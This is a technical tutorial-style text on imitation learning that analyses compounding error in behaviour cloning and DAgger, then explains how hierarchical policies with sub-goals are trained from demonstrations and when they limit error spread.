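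Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, object to counting whole episodes, which assumes that the expert labels all $T$ states in each one. In their method, the learner acts and then requests a label for just one state it visited. After $M$ labels the extra cost is of order $uT\ln|\Pi|/M$, whereas the guarantee for BC with $M$ recorded state–action pairs has $R$ in place of $u$. By this measure, interaction is worthwhile if a label on demand costs much less than $R/u$ times as much as a recorded one. In the building, with $R=40$ and $u=2$, that ratio is 20. On several of four simulated robot tasks with 1,000-step episodes, their method matched or beat BC with half as many labels.

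The favourable bounds for BC also depend on a deterministic expert. If the expert sometimes chooses at random and the loss at each step can be as high as 1, Foster and colleagues prove that the number of recordings needed can again grow with $T^2$, even when the learner uses one policy for all steps and can query the expert. Under a condition similar to recoverability, the growth is linear again. This matters for human demonstrators, who rarely respond to the same situation in exactly the same way.

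### Tests with longer and longer episodes

Foster and colleagues tested their prediction by changing the length of an episode while keeping the skill the same. They trained clones on episodes of 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged figure has to keep walking, and Beamrider, an Atari game where the player shoots enemies. They rescaled the rewards so that the expert's average total stayed the same. As episodes got longer, the gap between clone and expert hardly changed in Walker2d, and in Beamrider it shrank slightly, perhaps because longer recordings contain more data.

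In two other tasks, by contrast, the gap grew with the horizon. It grew slightly in Car, a small grid where the agent moves forward one row at a time and changes lanes to avoid obstacles. The obstacles are new in each episode, and a crash is permanent. The gap grew more in a language task, where a transformer had to close a series of brackets in the right order. In both tasks the expert's network had larger weights at longer horizons, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that the longer task needs a more complex policy. That would fit their theory, since $\ln|\Pi|$ would rise with $T$. But weight size is a rough proxy for complexity, and the Car result is closest to the mazes in this literature.

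In all four tasks, the clone had the same network architecture as the expert, which guaranteed that the learner's set of policies contained the expert's policy. This condition is called *realizability*. The derivation above also relied on it, in the assumption that some policy in $\Pi$ would fit every recording.

### When the learner cannot represent the expert

If $\Pi$ does not contain the expert's policy, the learner has to make errors somewhere, and a loss that sums per-step errors does not account for where they lead. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) construct cases where $\Pi$ contains a policy close to the expert, yet training with logarithmic loss selects one whose squared distance from the expert is about $T$ times as large. This distance compares the probabilities of whole episodes. Every loss made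 of per-step terms has this weakness in the worst case, including the losses in DAgger and its relatives. A method that compares whole episodes avoids the factor in principle, but requires an optimisation that the researchers consider impractical.

An experiment in *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) supports this. The researchers trained experts that had access to the full state of a simulated walker, dog or humanoid. The students received only the last three observations, which may leave the state uncertain. As episodes grew from 50 to 450 steps, the gap between student and expert performance grew strongly with BC and more weakly with DAgger, even after the researchers rescaled the rewards. They conclude that the mismatch between student and expert may be a more fundamental cause of horizon dependence than a shortage of data. This is plausible, but it rests on a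 comparison with the results of Foster and colleagues, who used different tasks. None of these experiments varied realizability itself.

Spencer and colleagues (2021) describe three regimes, which they distinguish first by realizability. They assume unlimited data, so any remaining error comes from the limits of the learner.

In their easy regime, $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy, and enough data reduce $\varepsilon$ to zero. In the other two it does not, and the outcome depends on the *density ratio* $C$, the largest value over all states of $d_{\hat\pi}(s)/d_{\pi^*}(s)$. If the learner spends 10% of its time in a cell where the expert spends 1%, $C$ is at least 10. The learner's error rate on its own states can be at most $C$ times its error rate on the expert's. Combining this with the bound that uses $u$ gives

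$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+\min(TCu\varepsilon,\ T^2\varepsilon)$$

In the "Goldilocks" regime, $C$ is finite and the extra cost grows only linearly with $T$, as long as $C$ and $u$ do not grow with $T$. In the hard regime, the learner reaches states that the expert never visits, so $C$ is infinite and only the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound remains.

In the building, $u=2$ and $T=40$, so the first term is smaller when $C$ is below 20. If the expert never leaves the route, $C$ becomes infinite as soon as the clone takes a wrong turn into another cell. If the expert occasionally slipped sideways and walked back, $C$ would stay finite for the neighbouring cells the expert had visited. With a simulator, the programmer can also see where the clone goes and give more weight to the recorded examples from those places. Spencer and colleagues show that accurate weights remove $C$ from the bound without new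 labels, but only if the expert has visited those places.

They suspect that the Goldilocks regime is common in real applications, but they could not show this on standard benchmarks because plain BC already did too well. With 25 recordings per task, it scored 500 out of 500 on balancing a pole, and 5,349 against the expert's 5,496 on Walker2d. Its clearest shortfall was on Ant, a four-legged figure, where it scored 3,353 against the expert's 4,186 and its scores varied widely. When they repeated experiments from papers that had reported weak results for BC, they got reasonable results by using better optimisation and different networks.

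Walker2d is also one of the two tasks where Foster and colleagues found no effect of the horizon. Their result confirms that BC can handle long episodes in the easy regime, but it is not evidence about the other two regimes.

### Is copying the last action a causal error?

The standard example of feedback in imitation learning is a car that keeps braking because it has just braked. Researchers disagree about what kind of failure this is. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine argued in 2019 that the policy has misidentified the cause of the expert's action. Their evidence was that a policy can drive worse when given more information, such as its own history. They proposed a remedy from causal inference, in which the learner intervenes to find out which inputs matter.

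Spencer and colleagues reply that a confounder is, technically, a hidden common cause. The previous state and action influence both the current state and the current action, but the learner could observe them in these experiments. BC would therefore find the right rule if it had unlimited data covering every situation and a rich enough set of policies, so they attribute the failure to limited data or a limited policy. "Repeat the last action" is correct on nearly every frame, so the errors occur mainly on the few frames where the driver changes pedal.

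They concede that a truly hidden cause would ruin BC no matter how much data it had. They also note that the causal remedy, like DAgger, needs the expert's help during training, though perhaps less of it.

Part of this dispute is about terminology. A policy that brakes because it braked a moment ago is relying on the wrong cause in the everyday sense, and it also suffers from a shift in its inputs. In practice, it matters more whether any relevant variable is hidden from the policy. Wider coverage and a better policy class should fix the failure if none is hidden, but can't be relied on to fix it otherwise. A grid-world agent whose input is the complete state can see every relevant variable.

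### Continuous actions can be much worse

So far, we have assumed that the learner either takes the expert's action or doesn't. But a continuous action, such as a steering angle, can be wrong by a hundredth of a degree. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* proves that such errors can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in systems that are stable in the strong sense that the effect of any small push dies away exponentially, with or without the expert at the controls.

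The theorem concerns families of tasks where a learner can achieve a small error on the expert's data. If the learner's policy is smooth and deterministic, then on some task in the family its error when acting is at least proportional to $1.05^T$ times that small error, up to a fixed ceiling. This holds for any training method that uses only the expert's data.

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the recordings. Each has two coordinates, and the relevant recordings vary only in the second, so the learner has to guess how strongly to respond to a deviation in the first. In one version of the construction, a policy that matches the recordings and responds with strength $a$ multiplies the deviation at each step by $1.5+a$ in one system and by $a-0.875$ in the other. The expert's response can depend on which system it is in, so it cancels the deviation in one step, with $a=-1.5$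 or $a=0.875$. The learner has to choose $a$ without that information. The two multipliers differ by 2.375 for any $a$, so at least one has an absolute value of 1.1875 or more. At that rate, a deviation of 0.001 grows to almost 1 in forty steps. Applying no control would be safe in both systems, but it would not match the recordings.

In simulations of such a system, the clone's validation loss fell during training while its performance got worse, and random actions did better than every trained policy. If the system is unstable without control, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that a policy's error can compound as $2^T$ even when its training error meets a standard bound.

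Policies that commit to several actions at a time are one way to avoid exponential error growth in stable systems. Ordinary BC with smooth policies also avoids it if the expert's recorded states are sufficiently spread out and the expert keeps the system stable. The reason is similar to the one behind a finite $C$. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that a good fit to the recordings guarantees a match only near the expert's own trajectories.

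The exponential result does not apply to a discrete grid world, because a learner there can match the expert's actions exactly. In the building, a policy that chooses "right" where the expert chose "right" has no error, and until its first mistake it stands in the expert's cell, so there is no small deviation to amplify. With continuous actions, an exact match is usually out of reach. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* gives the example of learning a smooth curve from $n$ exact points. The average error can fall to about $1/n$, but in the worst case the chance of predicting the exact value at a new point is still zero. If each action is counted as right or wrong, the policy is then always wrong, so $\varepsilon=1$ and $T^2\varepsilon$ gives no useful limit. Rounding the actions to a fixed set doesn't solve this, because the rounding error can also grow exponentially.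 Maze experiments can therefore test remedies for linear and quadratic error growth, but not for exponential growth.

### What to check before blaming compounding error

A cloned policy that fails on long tasks may have a simpler problem than compounding error. The easiest check is to measure its accuracy on the expert's states, first in the training recordings and then in held-out ones. If it cannot reproduce its training labels, the problem lies in the optimiser or the network, as Spencer and colleagues found when they repeated other people's experiments. If it fits the training data but not the held-out data, it may just need more recordings.

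It also matters whether the expert used information the learner doesn't have, such as a memory of earlier steps or a view of the whole map. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) tested how long a robot should follow a planned sequence of actions before planning again. Compounding errors clearly affected the best length of time only with the smallest dataset, which had 100 demonstrations. Whether the expert acted on the current state alone had a larger effect.

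A graph of cost against horizon can also mislead. When cost is summed over steps, the total rises with $T$ even if every mistake is repaired at once, so only growth faster than $T\varepsilon$ is compounding. The score should use the same scale at every horizon, and the longer task should be no harder per step than the shorter one. The bracket task did not meet the last condition.

If these checks find nothing wrong, the next step is to compare the policy's error rate on the states it visits with its error rate on the expert's states. If the environment hasn't changed, a large gap means the shift is policy-induced. Retraining the same network with DAgger then shows, as it did for the racing kart, whether the policy only lacked examples of recovering from its mistakes.

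## How is a policy with sub-goals trained from demonstrations?

DAgger improves a cloned policy by collecting new labels on the states the policy visits. Hierarchical imitation changes the policy's structure instead, and can often use the same recordings with a little extra labelling. A flat policy crosses the four-room building by choosing each of the twenty moves. A policy with sub-goals makes three larger choices (go to the room to the east, go to the room to the south, go to the charger), and other policies choose the individual moves.

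### The two levels

Le, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, build such a policy from three parts:

- The *meta-controller* $\mu$ maps the current state to a sub-goal $g$.
- Each sub-goal has a *sub-policy* $\pi_g$, which maps the state to a primitive action, here a single move.
- Each sub-goal also has a *termination rule* $\beta_g$, which maps the state to true or false. When it returns true, the sub-policy stops.

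An episode contains at most $H_{HI}$ sub-goals, and each sub-policy can take at most $H_{LO}$ primitive actions before it has to give up control, so the horizon is $T=H_{HI}\times H_{LO}$. In the building, four sub-goals of up to ten moves each give the usual $T=40$.

Suppose the first door is in the second row from the top and the second door is in the middle of its wall. The agent starts in the north-west corner, where $\mu$ chooses "east". Before each move the program evaluates $\beta_{east}$, and if it is false, $\pi_{east}$ picks the move. After seven moves the agent is just inside the north-east room, so $\beta_{east}$ returns true and $\mu$ chooses again from the new cell. It picks "south", which takes seven moves, and then "charger", which takes six. The *hand-off* is the moment when one sub-policy stops and the next starts.

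If $\pi_{east}$ has not found the door after ten moves, the program stops it and calls $\mu$ from wherever the agent is. The crossing needs three sub-goals and the episode allows four, so the agent can fail once and still arrive.

This design is close to the *options* framework from reinforcement learning. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of hierarchical methods, defines an option as a sub-policy, a termination function that gives the probability of stopping in each state, and an initiation set of states where the option may start. The definition from Le and colleagues has no initiation set, so it allows $\mu$ to choose "east" in a room with no eastern door.

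The designer also has to decide how large a sub-goal should be. In the lecture notes *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu warns against making sub-goals too large or too small. A sub-goal such as "cross the building" leaves the whole problem to the sub-policy, while "enter the next cell" leaves nearly all of it to the meta-controller.

### Cutting up a demonstration

Hierarchical behaviour cloning (h-BC) needs demonstrations in which the expert's sub-goals are visible. The algorithm from Le and colleagues has nine lines, which come down to six steps:

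1. Create an empty data set $D_{HI}$ for the meta-controller and an empty data set $D_g$ for each sub-goal.
2. Start a new episode and let the expert perform the task. The result is a list of triples $(s_h,g_h,\tau_h)$: the state where the expert chose a sub-goal, the sub-goal itself, and the states and actions that followed until the expert completed it.
3. For each triple, add all the state–action pairs in $\tau_h$ to the data set for sub-goal $g_h$.
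4. Add the single pair $(s_h,g_h)$ to $D_{HI}$.
5. Train each sub-policy $\pi_g$ to predict the actions in $D_g$.
6. Train the meta-controller $\mu$ to predict the sub-goals in $D_{HI}$.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat for every demonstration, and any supervised learning method works for the last two steps. One crossing of the building adds seven pairs to the data set for "east", seven to "south" and six to "charger". It also adds three pairs to $D_{HI}$, one for each choice of sub-goal.

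The two kinds of training don't interfere with each other. With the sub-goals known, the log-probability of the expert's choices in one demonstration is

$$\sum_h\Big[\ln\mu(g_h\mid s_h)+\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau_h}\ln\pi_{g_h}(a\mid s)\Big]$$

Each policy appears only in its own terms, so a programmer can maximise them separately, as ordinary cross-entropy problems.

If the termination rules must also be learned from data, the expert labels each state as finished or unfinished. A crossing then gives the rule for "east" seven negative examples and one positive example, the first cell beyond the door. In their maze experiments, Le and colleagues trained a small termination classifier alongside each sub-policy.

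The sub-policies have labels for the same twenty cells as a flat policy would, and the meta-controller has labels for only three, however many crossings the expert records. Cutting up the recordings adds information about the expert's intentions, but no data from new parts of the building.

### Where the sub-goals come from

The most direct way to get sub-goals is to have an expert name each one and mark where it ends. Le and colleagues used five sub-goals for a maze of sixteen rooms: go north, south, east or west to the next room, or go to the target. The expert took about five moves to complete a sub-goal and needed about ten to twelve sub-goals per episode.

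A program can sometimes add these labels afterwards. In *Neural Modular Control for Embodied Question Answering*, Das, Gkioxari and colleagues (2018) trained an agent that walks through a simulated house to answer questions such as what colour the sofa is. They computed the shortest path to the sofa and cut it wherever it passed from one room to another. Their rules label a segment "find room" if the agent has to pick the right door, "exit room" if there is only one door besides the one it entered by, and "find object" once it is in the target's room. In the four-room building, these rules would label the crossing "find the north-east room", "exit room" and "find the charger". The method needs a map of the rooms and objects in the training houses, but not in the test houses.

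Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Relay Policy Learning*, avoid labels by treating later states of a recording as targets. If the demonstrator took action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and was in state $s_{t+w}$ some $w$ steps later, then $a_t$ is a sensible action for an agent in $s_t$ that wants to reach $s_{t+w}$. The lower level trains on the triple $(s_t,a_t,s_{t+w})$ for every $w$ up to a window $W_{LO}$. The upper level trains on

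$$\left(s_t,\ s_{t+\min(w,W_{LO})},\ s_{t+w}\right)$$

for every $w$ up to a larger window $W_{HI}$. Here $s_{t+w}$ is the final target, and the middle entry is the sub-goal that the upper level should propose, which is the state $W_{LO}$ steps ahead or the target itself if that is nearer. One sub-policy, with the sub-goal as an extra input, replaces the separate $\pi_g$.

Their experiments used windows of 30 and 260 steps. With windows of 5 and 20, one crossing of the building would yield 90 examples for the lower level and 210 for the upper, all from the same twenty starting cells. At test time the upper level needs a final target state as input, and that target should resemble the ones that demonstrators reached. *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning* (2019), which uses a similar relabelling for a flat policy, points out that the method also assumes the demonstration is the fastest route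 between any two of its states. If the demonstrator wandered round a room before leaving it, the policy will learn the detour from some of the new labels.

A latent-variable model infers the sub-goals from states and actions alone. *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery* (2022) explains that this is much harder than cloning one policy, because the program must learn several policies at once without knowing which of them produced each action. The sum above no longer applies, since the model has to consider every way of cutting the recording and every assignment of sub-goals to the pieces. There are 171 ways to cut twenty moves into three non-empty pieces. With five possible sub-goals for each piece, that makes 21,375 candidate explanations of one crossing.

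*CompILE* (Kipf, Li and colleagues, 2018) trains one network to infer where to cut a demonstration into segments and a code for each segment, and another to reproduce the actions from the codes. The programmer still has to supply some prior knowledge, namely the maximum number of segments, the number of possible codes and a typical segment length, which makes the model less likely to make every move its own segment or treat the whole recording as one. Kipf and colleagues describe supplying the correct number of segments as weak supervision. In many such systems, cloning leaves the upper level unfinished, and researchers then use reinforcement learning to train a policy that chooses among the codes.

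| Source of sub-goals | What it needs besides states and actions | How the upper level learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert labels | A name and an end point for every segment | It copies the expert's choice at the start of each segment |
| Later states | Two window lengths, and a target state at test time | It copies a state further along the recording |
| Latent-variable model | Limits on the number of segments and codes, and a typical length | Often from a reward, after cloning |

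The expert can also give partial labels. Kipf and colleagues mention TACO, a method in which the expert lists the sub-goals in order but doesn't say where each one ends.

### When to choose again

The meta-controller can choose a new sub-goal when the agent completes the old one, or after a fixed number of steps $n$. Gupta and colleagues use a fixed interval of 30 steps, whether or not the agent has reached its target. A fixed interval needs no test for completion, but it rarely matches the number of steps a sub-goal takes. With $n=10$ in the building, $\pi_{east}$ would reach the north-east room after seven moves and then make three more in a room where it has no training data. A shorter interval wastes fewer moves but calls the meta-controller more often.

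The choice also affects the training data. With $n=5$, the program would call the meta-controller after five, ten and fifteen moves, when the agent is in cells where h-BC never recorded a choice of sub-goal. A meta-controller that runs on a clock should therefore train on every state in the recording, paired with the sub-goal the expert was pursuing there. That gives twenty pairs per crossing instead of three. The relabelling method of Gupta and colleagues already draws upper-level examples from every time step.

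Choosing the next sub-goal when the current one is complete avoids the wasted moves, but it requires a way to detect completion. In a grid world, the programmer can compare the agent's cell with a list of the cells in the next room. Das and colleagues instead gave each sub-policy an extra "stop" action, with a step limit in case the sub-policy never used it.

Detecting when a sub-task is complete is harder for robots. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve*, trained a separate network to classify progress through the current sub-task into eleven categories. The labels came from elapsed time in segmented demonstrations, and only the top category triggers a switch to the next sub-task. In a segment of 110 frames, the last ten would count as complete. The network switched on time in 77.0% of test cases when given a single camera frame and in 96.6% when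 given six. A single image of a robot beside an object may not show whether the robot has just put the object down or is about to pick it up.

Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, compared three rules on simulated robot tasks while keeping the rest of the system fixed. Detecting completion worked consistently well, but the detector had access to the simulator's internal state, which a real robot would not have. Having the upper level predict each sub-goal's duration in advance worked worst, probably because the lower level's speed varied too much. Fixed intervals caused time-outs on multi-step tasks when they were too long, and the researchers recommend four to eight seconds.

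### Missed and false completions

A completion test can fail in two ways. In a *missed completion*, the test returns false after the agent has reached the sub-goal. In the building, $\pi_{east}$ would then keep acting in the north-east room, although its training data end at the door. In a *false completion*, the test returns true before the agent reaches the sub-goal. If $\beta_{east}$ does this in the middle of the first room, $\mu$ has to choose the next sub-goal in a cell where it has no label. It may well choose "south", and $\pi_{south}$ then starts in a room that is not in its training data.

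The Stanford CS 224R lecture slides *Hierarchy in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* warn that a completion test can miss a completion and leave the agent stuck in one sub-policy permanently, whereas a wrong sub-goal under a fixed interval lasts only $n$ steps. The limit $H_{LO}$ prevents the agent from getting stuck permanently, but the agent still loses time. *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark for long robot tasks, measured a visual completion test over 23,145 calls. When the test reported success, it was right 88.6% of the time, but it detected only 61.8% of true completions. After a missed completion, the robot kept working on the finished sub-goal, and on one group of tasks it ran out of budget before starting 4.4% of the sub-goals.

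False completions were rarer in *MobiAgent* (2026), a study of a mobile robot, but they did far more harm, because every later sub-task depended on the one wrongly marked as complete. In one case the robot stopped slightly too far from a rubbish can. The next sub-task was to pick up the can, which was impossible from there, and the robot kept trying to grasp it until it ran out of attempts. Only then could the system detect the failure and make a new plan.

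A completion test doesn't have to be perfect. When Hu and colleagues made their detector less accurate, the system tolerated moderate error but performed significantly worse at high error rates. If a test misses a completion, it can still catch it at the next check. A test that recognises 61.8% of completions would miss five checks in a row less than 1% of the time if its errors were independent. But a real detector looking at the same scene may repeat its mistake, which can make the delay much longer. A designer who has to favour one error should usually favour missed completions over false ones and add a time limit.

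### Both levels are still clones

Every policy in h-BC learns only from states the expert visited, so each level has its own policy-induced shift. At the lower level, $\pi_{east}$ can miss the door and end up in cells without labels, just as a flat policy can. At the upper level, $\mu$ can choose "south" in the first room, and the agent may then reach the south-west room, where $\mu$ has no data for its next choice.

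The levels also affect each other. The meta-controller is trained on the states where the expert finished each sub-goal, but when the system runs, it has to choose the next sub-goal in the states where the sub-policies actually stop. Das and colleagues say that the upper policy in their system "essentially trains assuming perfect sub-policies". After cloning, neither level had been trained to coordinate with the other or to recover from its own mistakes.

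Their results fit that description. When the agent started 30 moves from the object, the cloned hierarchy ended 4.14 metres away on average, against 4.25 for an earlier system without named sub-goals. From 50 moves away, the hierarchy did slightly worse, at 8.43 metres against 8.12. Reinforcement learning then reduced its distances to 3.72 and 7.94 metres. This stage exposed the policies to the consequences of their own errors, but it also added a reward and more training, so better coordination may not explain the whole gain. Gupta and colleagues also report that compounding errors often spoiled long tasks after the imitation stage, and they too turned to reinforcement learning.

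Ideally, each level would train with the finished version of the other, but neither exists at the start. Stanford CS 224R recommends training them separately first, then adapting at least one to the other's weaknesses. One way is to freeze the sub-policies and apply DAgger to the meta-controller. A person watches the robot and overrides bad sub-goals with spoken instructions, such as "move closer to the cup", which become new training data for the meta-controller. The meta-controller then learns from the states that the real sub-policies produce, while the sub-policies keep any faults they had.

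## By what mechanisms could sub-goals keep errors from spreading?

h-BC trains both levels only on the expert's states, so the training procedure does not by itself stop a mistake from spreading. If sub-goals help, they must either limit the damage after a mistake or make mistakes rarer. They could do this in several ways, each of which depends on a condition that a task may not meet.

### Containing the damage within one sub-goal

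The simplest mechanism is to contain each error within the sub-goal where it occurs. An agent that goes wrong on its way to the first door may waste the time set aside for that sub-goal, but once it reaches the next room, the next sub-policy starts afresh. The calculation below is an illustration, not a published theorem, and applies the first-mistake argument behind the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound to each level in turn.

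An episode has $H_{HI}$ sub-goals of $H_{LO}$ steps each, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon_{LO}$ be the probability that a sub-policy chooses a different action from the expert in a state the expert visits while pursuing the same sub-goal. Let $\varepsilon_{HI}$ be the probability that the meta-controller picks a different sub-goal from the expert in a state where the expert picked one. The calculation also requires a *hand-off condition*: the next sub-policy starts from the same distribution of states as in its training data, whatever went wrong during the previous sub-goal.

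While the meta-controller chooses correctly, each sub-goal is then a separate task of length $H_{LO}$. The extra cost of each is at most $H_{LO}^2\varepsilon_{LO}$, and there are $H_{HI}$ of them, which gives

$$H_{HI}\times H_{LO}^2\,\varepsilon_{LO}=T\,H_{LO}\,\varepsilon_{LO}$$

The hand-off condition gives no protection against a wrong sub-goal, which may send the agent into a room the expert never entered. Until its first wrong choice, the meta-controller faces the expert's own decision points, so the chance that it ever goes wrong is at most $H_{HI}\varepsilon_{HI}$. In the worst case it then loses the whole episode, $H_{HI}H_{LO}$ steps. Adding the two levels gives

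$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\ \le\ T\,H_{LO}\,\varepsilon_{LO}+H_{HI}^2\,H_{LO}\,\varepsilon_{HI}$$

Take $T=100$, $H_{LO}=5$ and $H_{HI}=20$, and suppose that the flat policy and the sub-policies both err at a rate of 0.001.

| Meta-controller's error $\varepsilon_{HI}$ | Low-level term | Upper-level term | Hierarchical bound | Flat bound $T^2\varepsilon$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 10 |
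| 0.00475 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 20 | 20.5 | 10 |

With a meta-controller that is right 99% of the time, the bound is therefore about twice as bad as it would be without sub-goals. The two bounds are equal when $\varepsilon_{HI}$ is $H_{LO}(1-1/H_{HI})$ times the flat error rate, which is 4.75 times here.

The meta-controller could easily be that inaccurate, since it gets only one label for every five the flat policy gets. If error rates were inversely proportional to the number of labels, $\varepsilon_{HI}$ would be 0.005 and the hierarchical bound would be 10.5, slightly worse than the flat one. But choosing among a few rooms may be easier than choosing every move, which would favour the hierarchy. Both bounds are worst-case guarantees, so the method with the larger bound could still perform better on a real task.

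The low-level term has the same form as the $uT\varepsilon$ bound that Ross and colleagues proved, with the recoverability $u$ equal to $H_{LO}$. Here the hand-off rather than the expert repairs a mistake, after at most $H_{LO}$ steps. The containment bound requires the hand-off condition but no labels on the learner's own states. Sub-goals therefore help through this mechanism only if they make mistakes recoverable. They cannot make every mistake recoverable. In the sixteen-room maze that Le and colleagues used, stepping into lava ends the episode, so the agent never reaches another hand-off.

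Without the hand-off condition, a mistake during one sub-goal can ruin all the later ones, and the low-level term returns to $T^2\varepsilon_{LO}$. The upper-level term remains, so even with $\varepsilon_{HI}=0.001$ the hierarchical bound is 12, against 10 for the flat policy. Occasional bad hand-offs also raise the low-level term. It goes from 0.5 to 1.45 if one in ten of the sub-goals that contain a mistake ends in a bad hand-off and each bad hand-off loses up to the full 100 steps.

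### Clean hand-offs

In the four-room building, an agent can enter the north-east room from the north-west only through one door cell, so an agent that gets through starts the next sub-goal in the same cell as the expert, whatever mistakes it made in the first room. However, a flat policy that gets through the door also returns to the expert's route. The sub-goal layer therefore adds something only if its sub-policy is more likely than the flat policy to reach the door after a mistake. There is no reason to expect this of plain h-BC, since $\pi_{east}$ has the same labels in the first room as the flat policy.

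On robots, a hand-off can fail even when the previous sub-policy succeeded. Wagh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams*, separately cloned skills such as opening a drawer or putting a bowl on a plate, then ran them in sequences of three in simulated kitchens. They focused on ten sequences where chaining works especially badly. The skills succeeded 79% of the time on average when each started from its usual scene. If they failed independently and the hand-offs did no harm, about 49% of the sequences would succeed ($0.79^3$), but 88.5% of runs completed the first skill, 34.3% the first two and 7.6% all three.

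When the simulator reset the whole scene to the state the next skill expected, success rose to 51.8%. The 49% estimate is rough, because some skills are much harder than others, but it suggests that the hand-offs account for most of the shortfall. The arm's position was not the main problem, since resetting the arm alone raised success only from 9.8% to 13.2% in a separate run. Resetting the arm and drawers raised it to 21.2%, and resetting the arm and displaced objects raised it to 26.8%, compared with 51.8% for resetting everything.

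*Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) distinguishes this problem from ordinary compounding error, because the first skill may finish correctly but in a state unfamiliar to the next skill. *Long-VLA* (2025) reports the same pattern on another robot benchmark, where individual tasks succeeded less often in a continuous sequence than when they began from familiar states.

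h-BC should suffer less from this problem when it cuts whole demonstrations into segments. Each segment begins where the expert's previous one ended, so if the expert left a drawer open, the next sub-policy's training data show an open drawer. The learner may still leave the scene in a different condition.

*BOSS* (2025), which introduced the benchmark behind the kitchen experiments, describes methods that enforce the condition by training an extra policy to bridge two skills, widening the range of starting states for the next skill, or pushing the end states of one skill towards the starting states of the next. Widening the range can make the number of states to cover grow quickly. *SkillWeave* (2026) instead moves the robot's arm and hand after each sub-task, within a time limit, until their positions resemble those at the start of the next policy's demonstrations. This would probably have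 helped little in the kitchens of Wagh and colleagues, since most of the trouble came from the drawers and objects.

Wagh and colleagues trained a policy that restores the scene, which raised success on three-skill sequences from 7.6% to 26.5%. Restoration can also undo necessary work, for example by closing a drawer when the next skill has to put a bowl in it.

### Learning one skill from many rooms

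Reusing a sub-policy across rooms can supply the labels a straying agent needs to find the door from cells off the expert's route in that room. In a larger building with sixteen identical rooms and a door in the middle of each dividing wall, a flat policy that stores a separate action for every cell has to learn each room from scratch. One "go north" sub-policy that receives only the agent's position within the room can learn from every northward crossing in the building. If the expert enters one room from the west and another from the south, the two crossings label different cells of the same five-by-five table. An agent that strays in one room may then reach a position that the expert demonstrated in another.

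Reusing sub-policies also leaves less to learn. Foster and colleagues proved that the chance of any disagreement during an episode is at most $\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/N$, where $N$ is the number of recordings. Excluding door cells, the flat table has 400 cells with four possible moves each, so $\ln|\Pi|\approx555$. Five shared sub-policies (one for each direction and one for the charger) need 25 cells each, and a meta-controller that chooses one of five sub-goals in each room adds sixteen entries, for a total of $\ln|\Pi|\approx199$. With 1,000 recordings and $\delta=0.05$, the bound falls from about 56% to about 20%.

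The saving comes from using the same sub-policies in different rooms, much as a flat network uses the same policy at different time steps. Sub-goals alone don't produce it, because with five separate sub-policies for every room, $\ln|\Pi|$ would be about 2,800, five times the figure for the flat policy.

A flat network can also share what it learns between rooms, if its inputs make their similarity easy to find. When Le and colleagues compare flat and hierarchical DAgger theoretically, they give both learners the same policy class, so the advantage they derive for the hierarchy cannot come from a smaller class.

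Reuse works only if states that look the same to the sub-policy require the same action. If one room's northern door is in the middle of the wall and another's is in the corner, a sub-policy whose only input is its position within the room cannot be right in both. Pooling the data would then keep $\varepsilon_{LO}$ above some minimum, however much data there was. In the mazes of Le and colleagues, the openings vary and the learner receives a picture of the whole maze. The network can therefore locate the door, but it has to learn that a crossing in one room resembles a crossing in another.

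In *OPAL*, Ajay, Kumar and colleagues (2020) reused skills across tasks. They took recordings of a simulated four-legged ant wandering through mazes with no destination, and used ten-step stretches of them to train a low-level policy that turns a short numerical code into a movement. They then cloned an upper policy from just ten successful crossings of the maze. Together, the two policies succeeded in 81.5% of attempts in a medium maze and 63.5% in a large one, compared with 30.1% and 9.2% for plain BC. The low-level policy had already learned to walk from the wandering data, so the ten demonstrations mostly had to teach the route. Part of the gain may come from the extra data rather than the two-level structure, but this may not matter much in practice, since recordings without a destination are often easier to collect than demonstrations of a particular task.

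### Choosing again from wherever the agent is

If the agent reaches the north-east room but then wanders back through the door it came in by, a meta-controller that chooses from the current state can pick "east" again. But a flat policy also chooses every move from the current state, so re-planning reduces error only if the meta-controller is more reliable than the flat policy off the expert's route.

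A coarser input could make the meta-controller more reliable. If it receives only the name of the current room, the usual crossing supplies a label for three of the four rooms, and a stray step within one of those rooms no longer takes it outside its training data.

The agent's position within the room sometimes matters, though. In *Realizable Abstractions*, Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025) describe a grid world where an agent can enter the same room either 11 or 21 steps from the exit. They multiply the value of an outcome by 0.95 for each step of delay, so reaching the exit is worth about 0.57 from the nearer entrance and 0.34 from the farther one. A model that assigns one number to the whole room has to be wrong about at least one entrance. They solve this by also giving the upper level the previous room, which usually shows where the agent came in.

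How often to choose a sub-goal is a separate decision. *HIQL* (Park, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) chooses one at every step. An isolated wrong choice then lasts one step instead of $H_{LO}$, but the agent makes $H_{LO}$ times as many choices. If the next choice always corrects the mistake, the expected number of steps spent on wrong sub-goals is $T\varepsilon_{HI}$ either way. Frequent choices are more useful when something unexpected happens partway through a sub-goal and the meta-controller can respond correctly. They don't help if the meta-controller always makes the same wrong choice in a given state.

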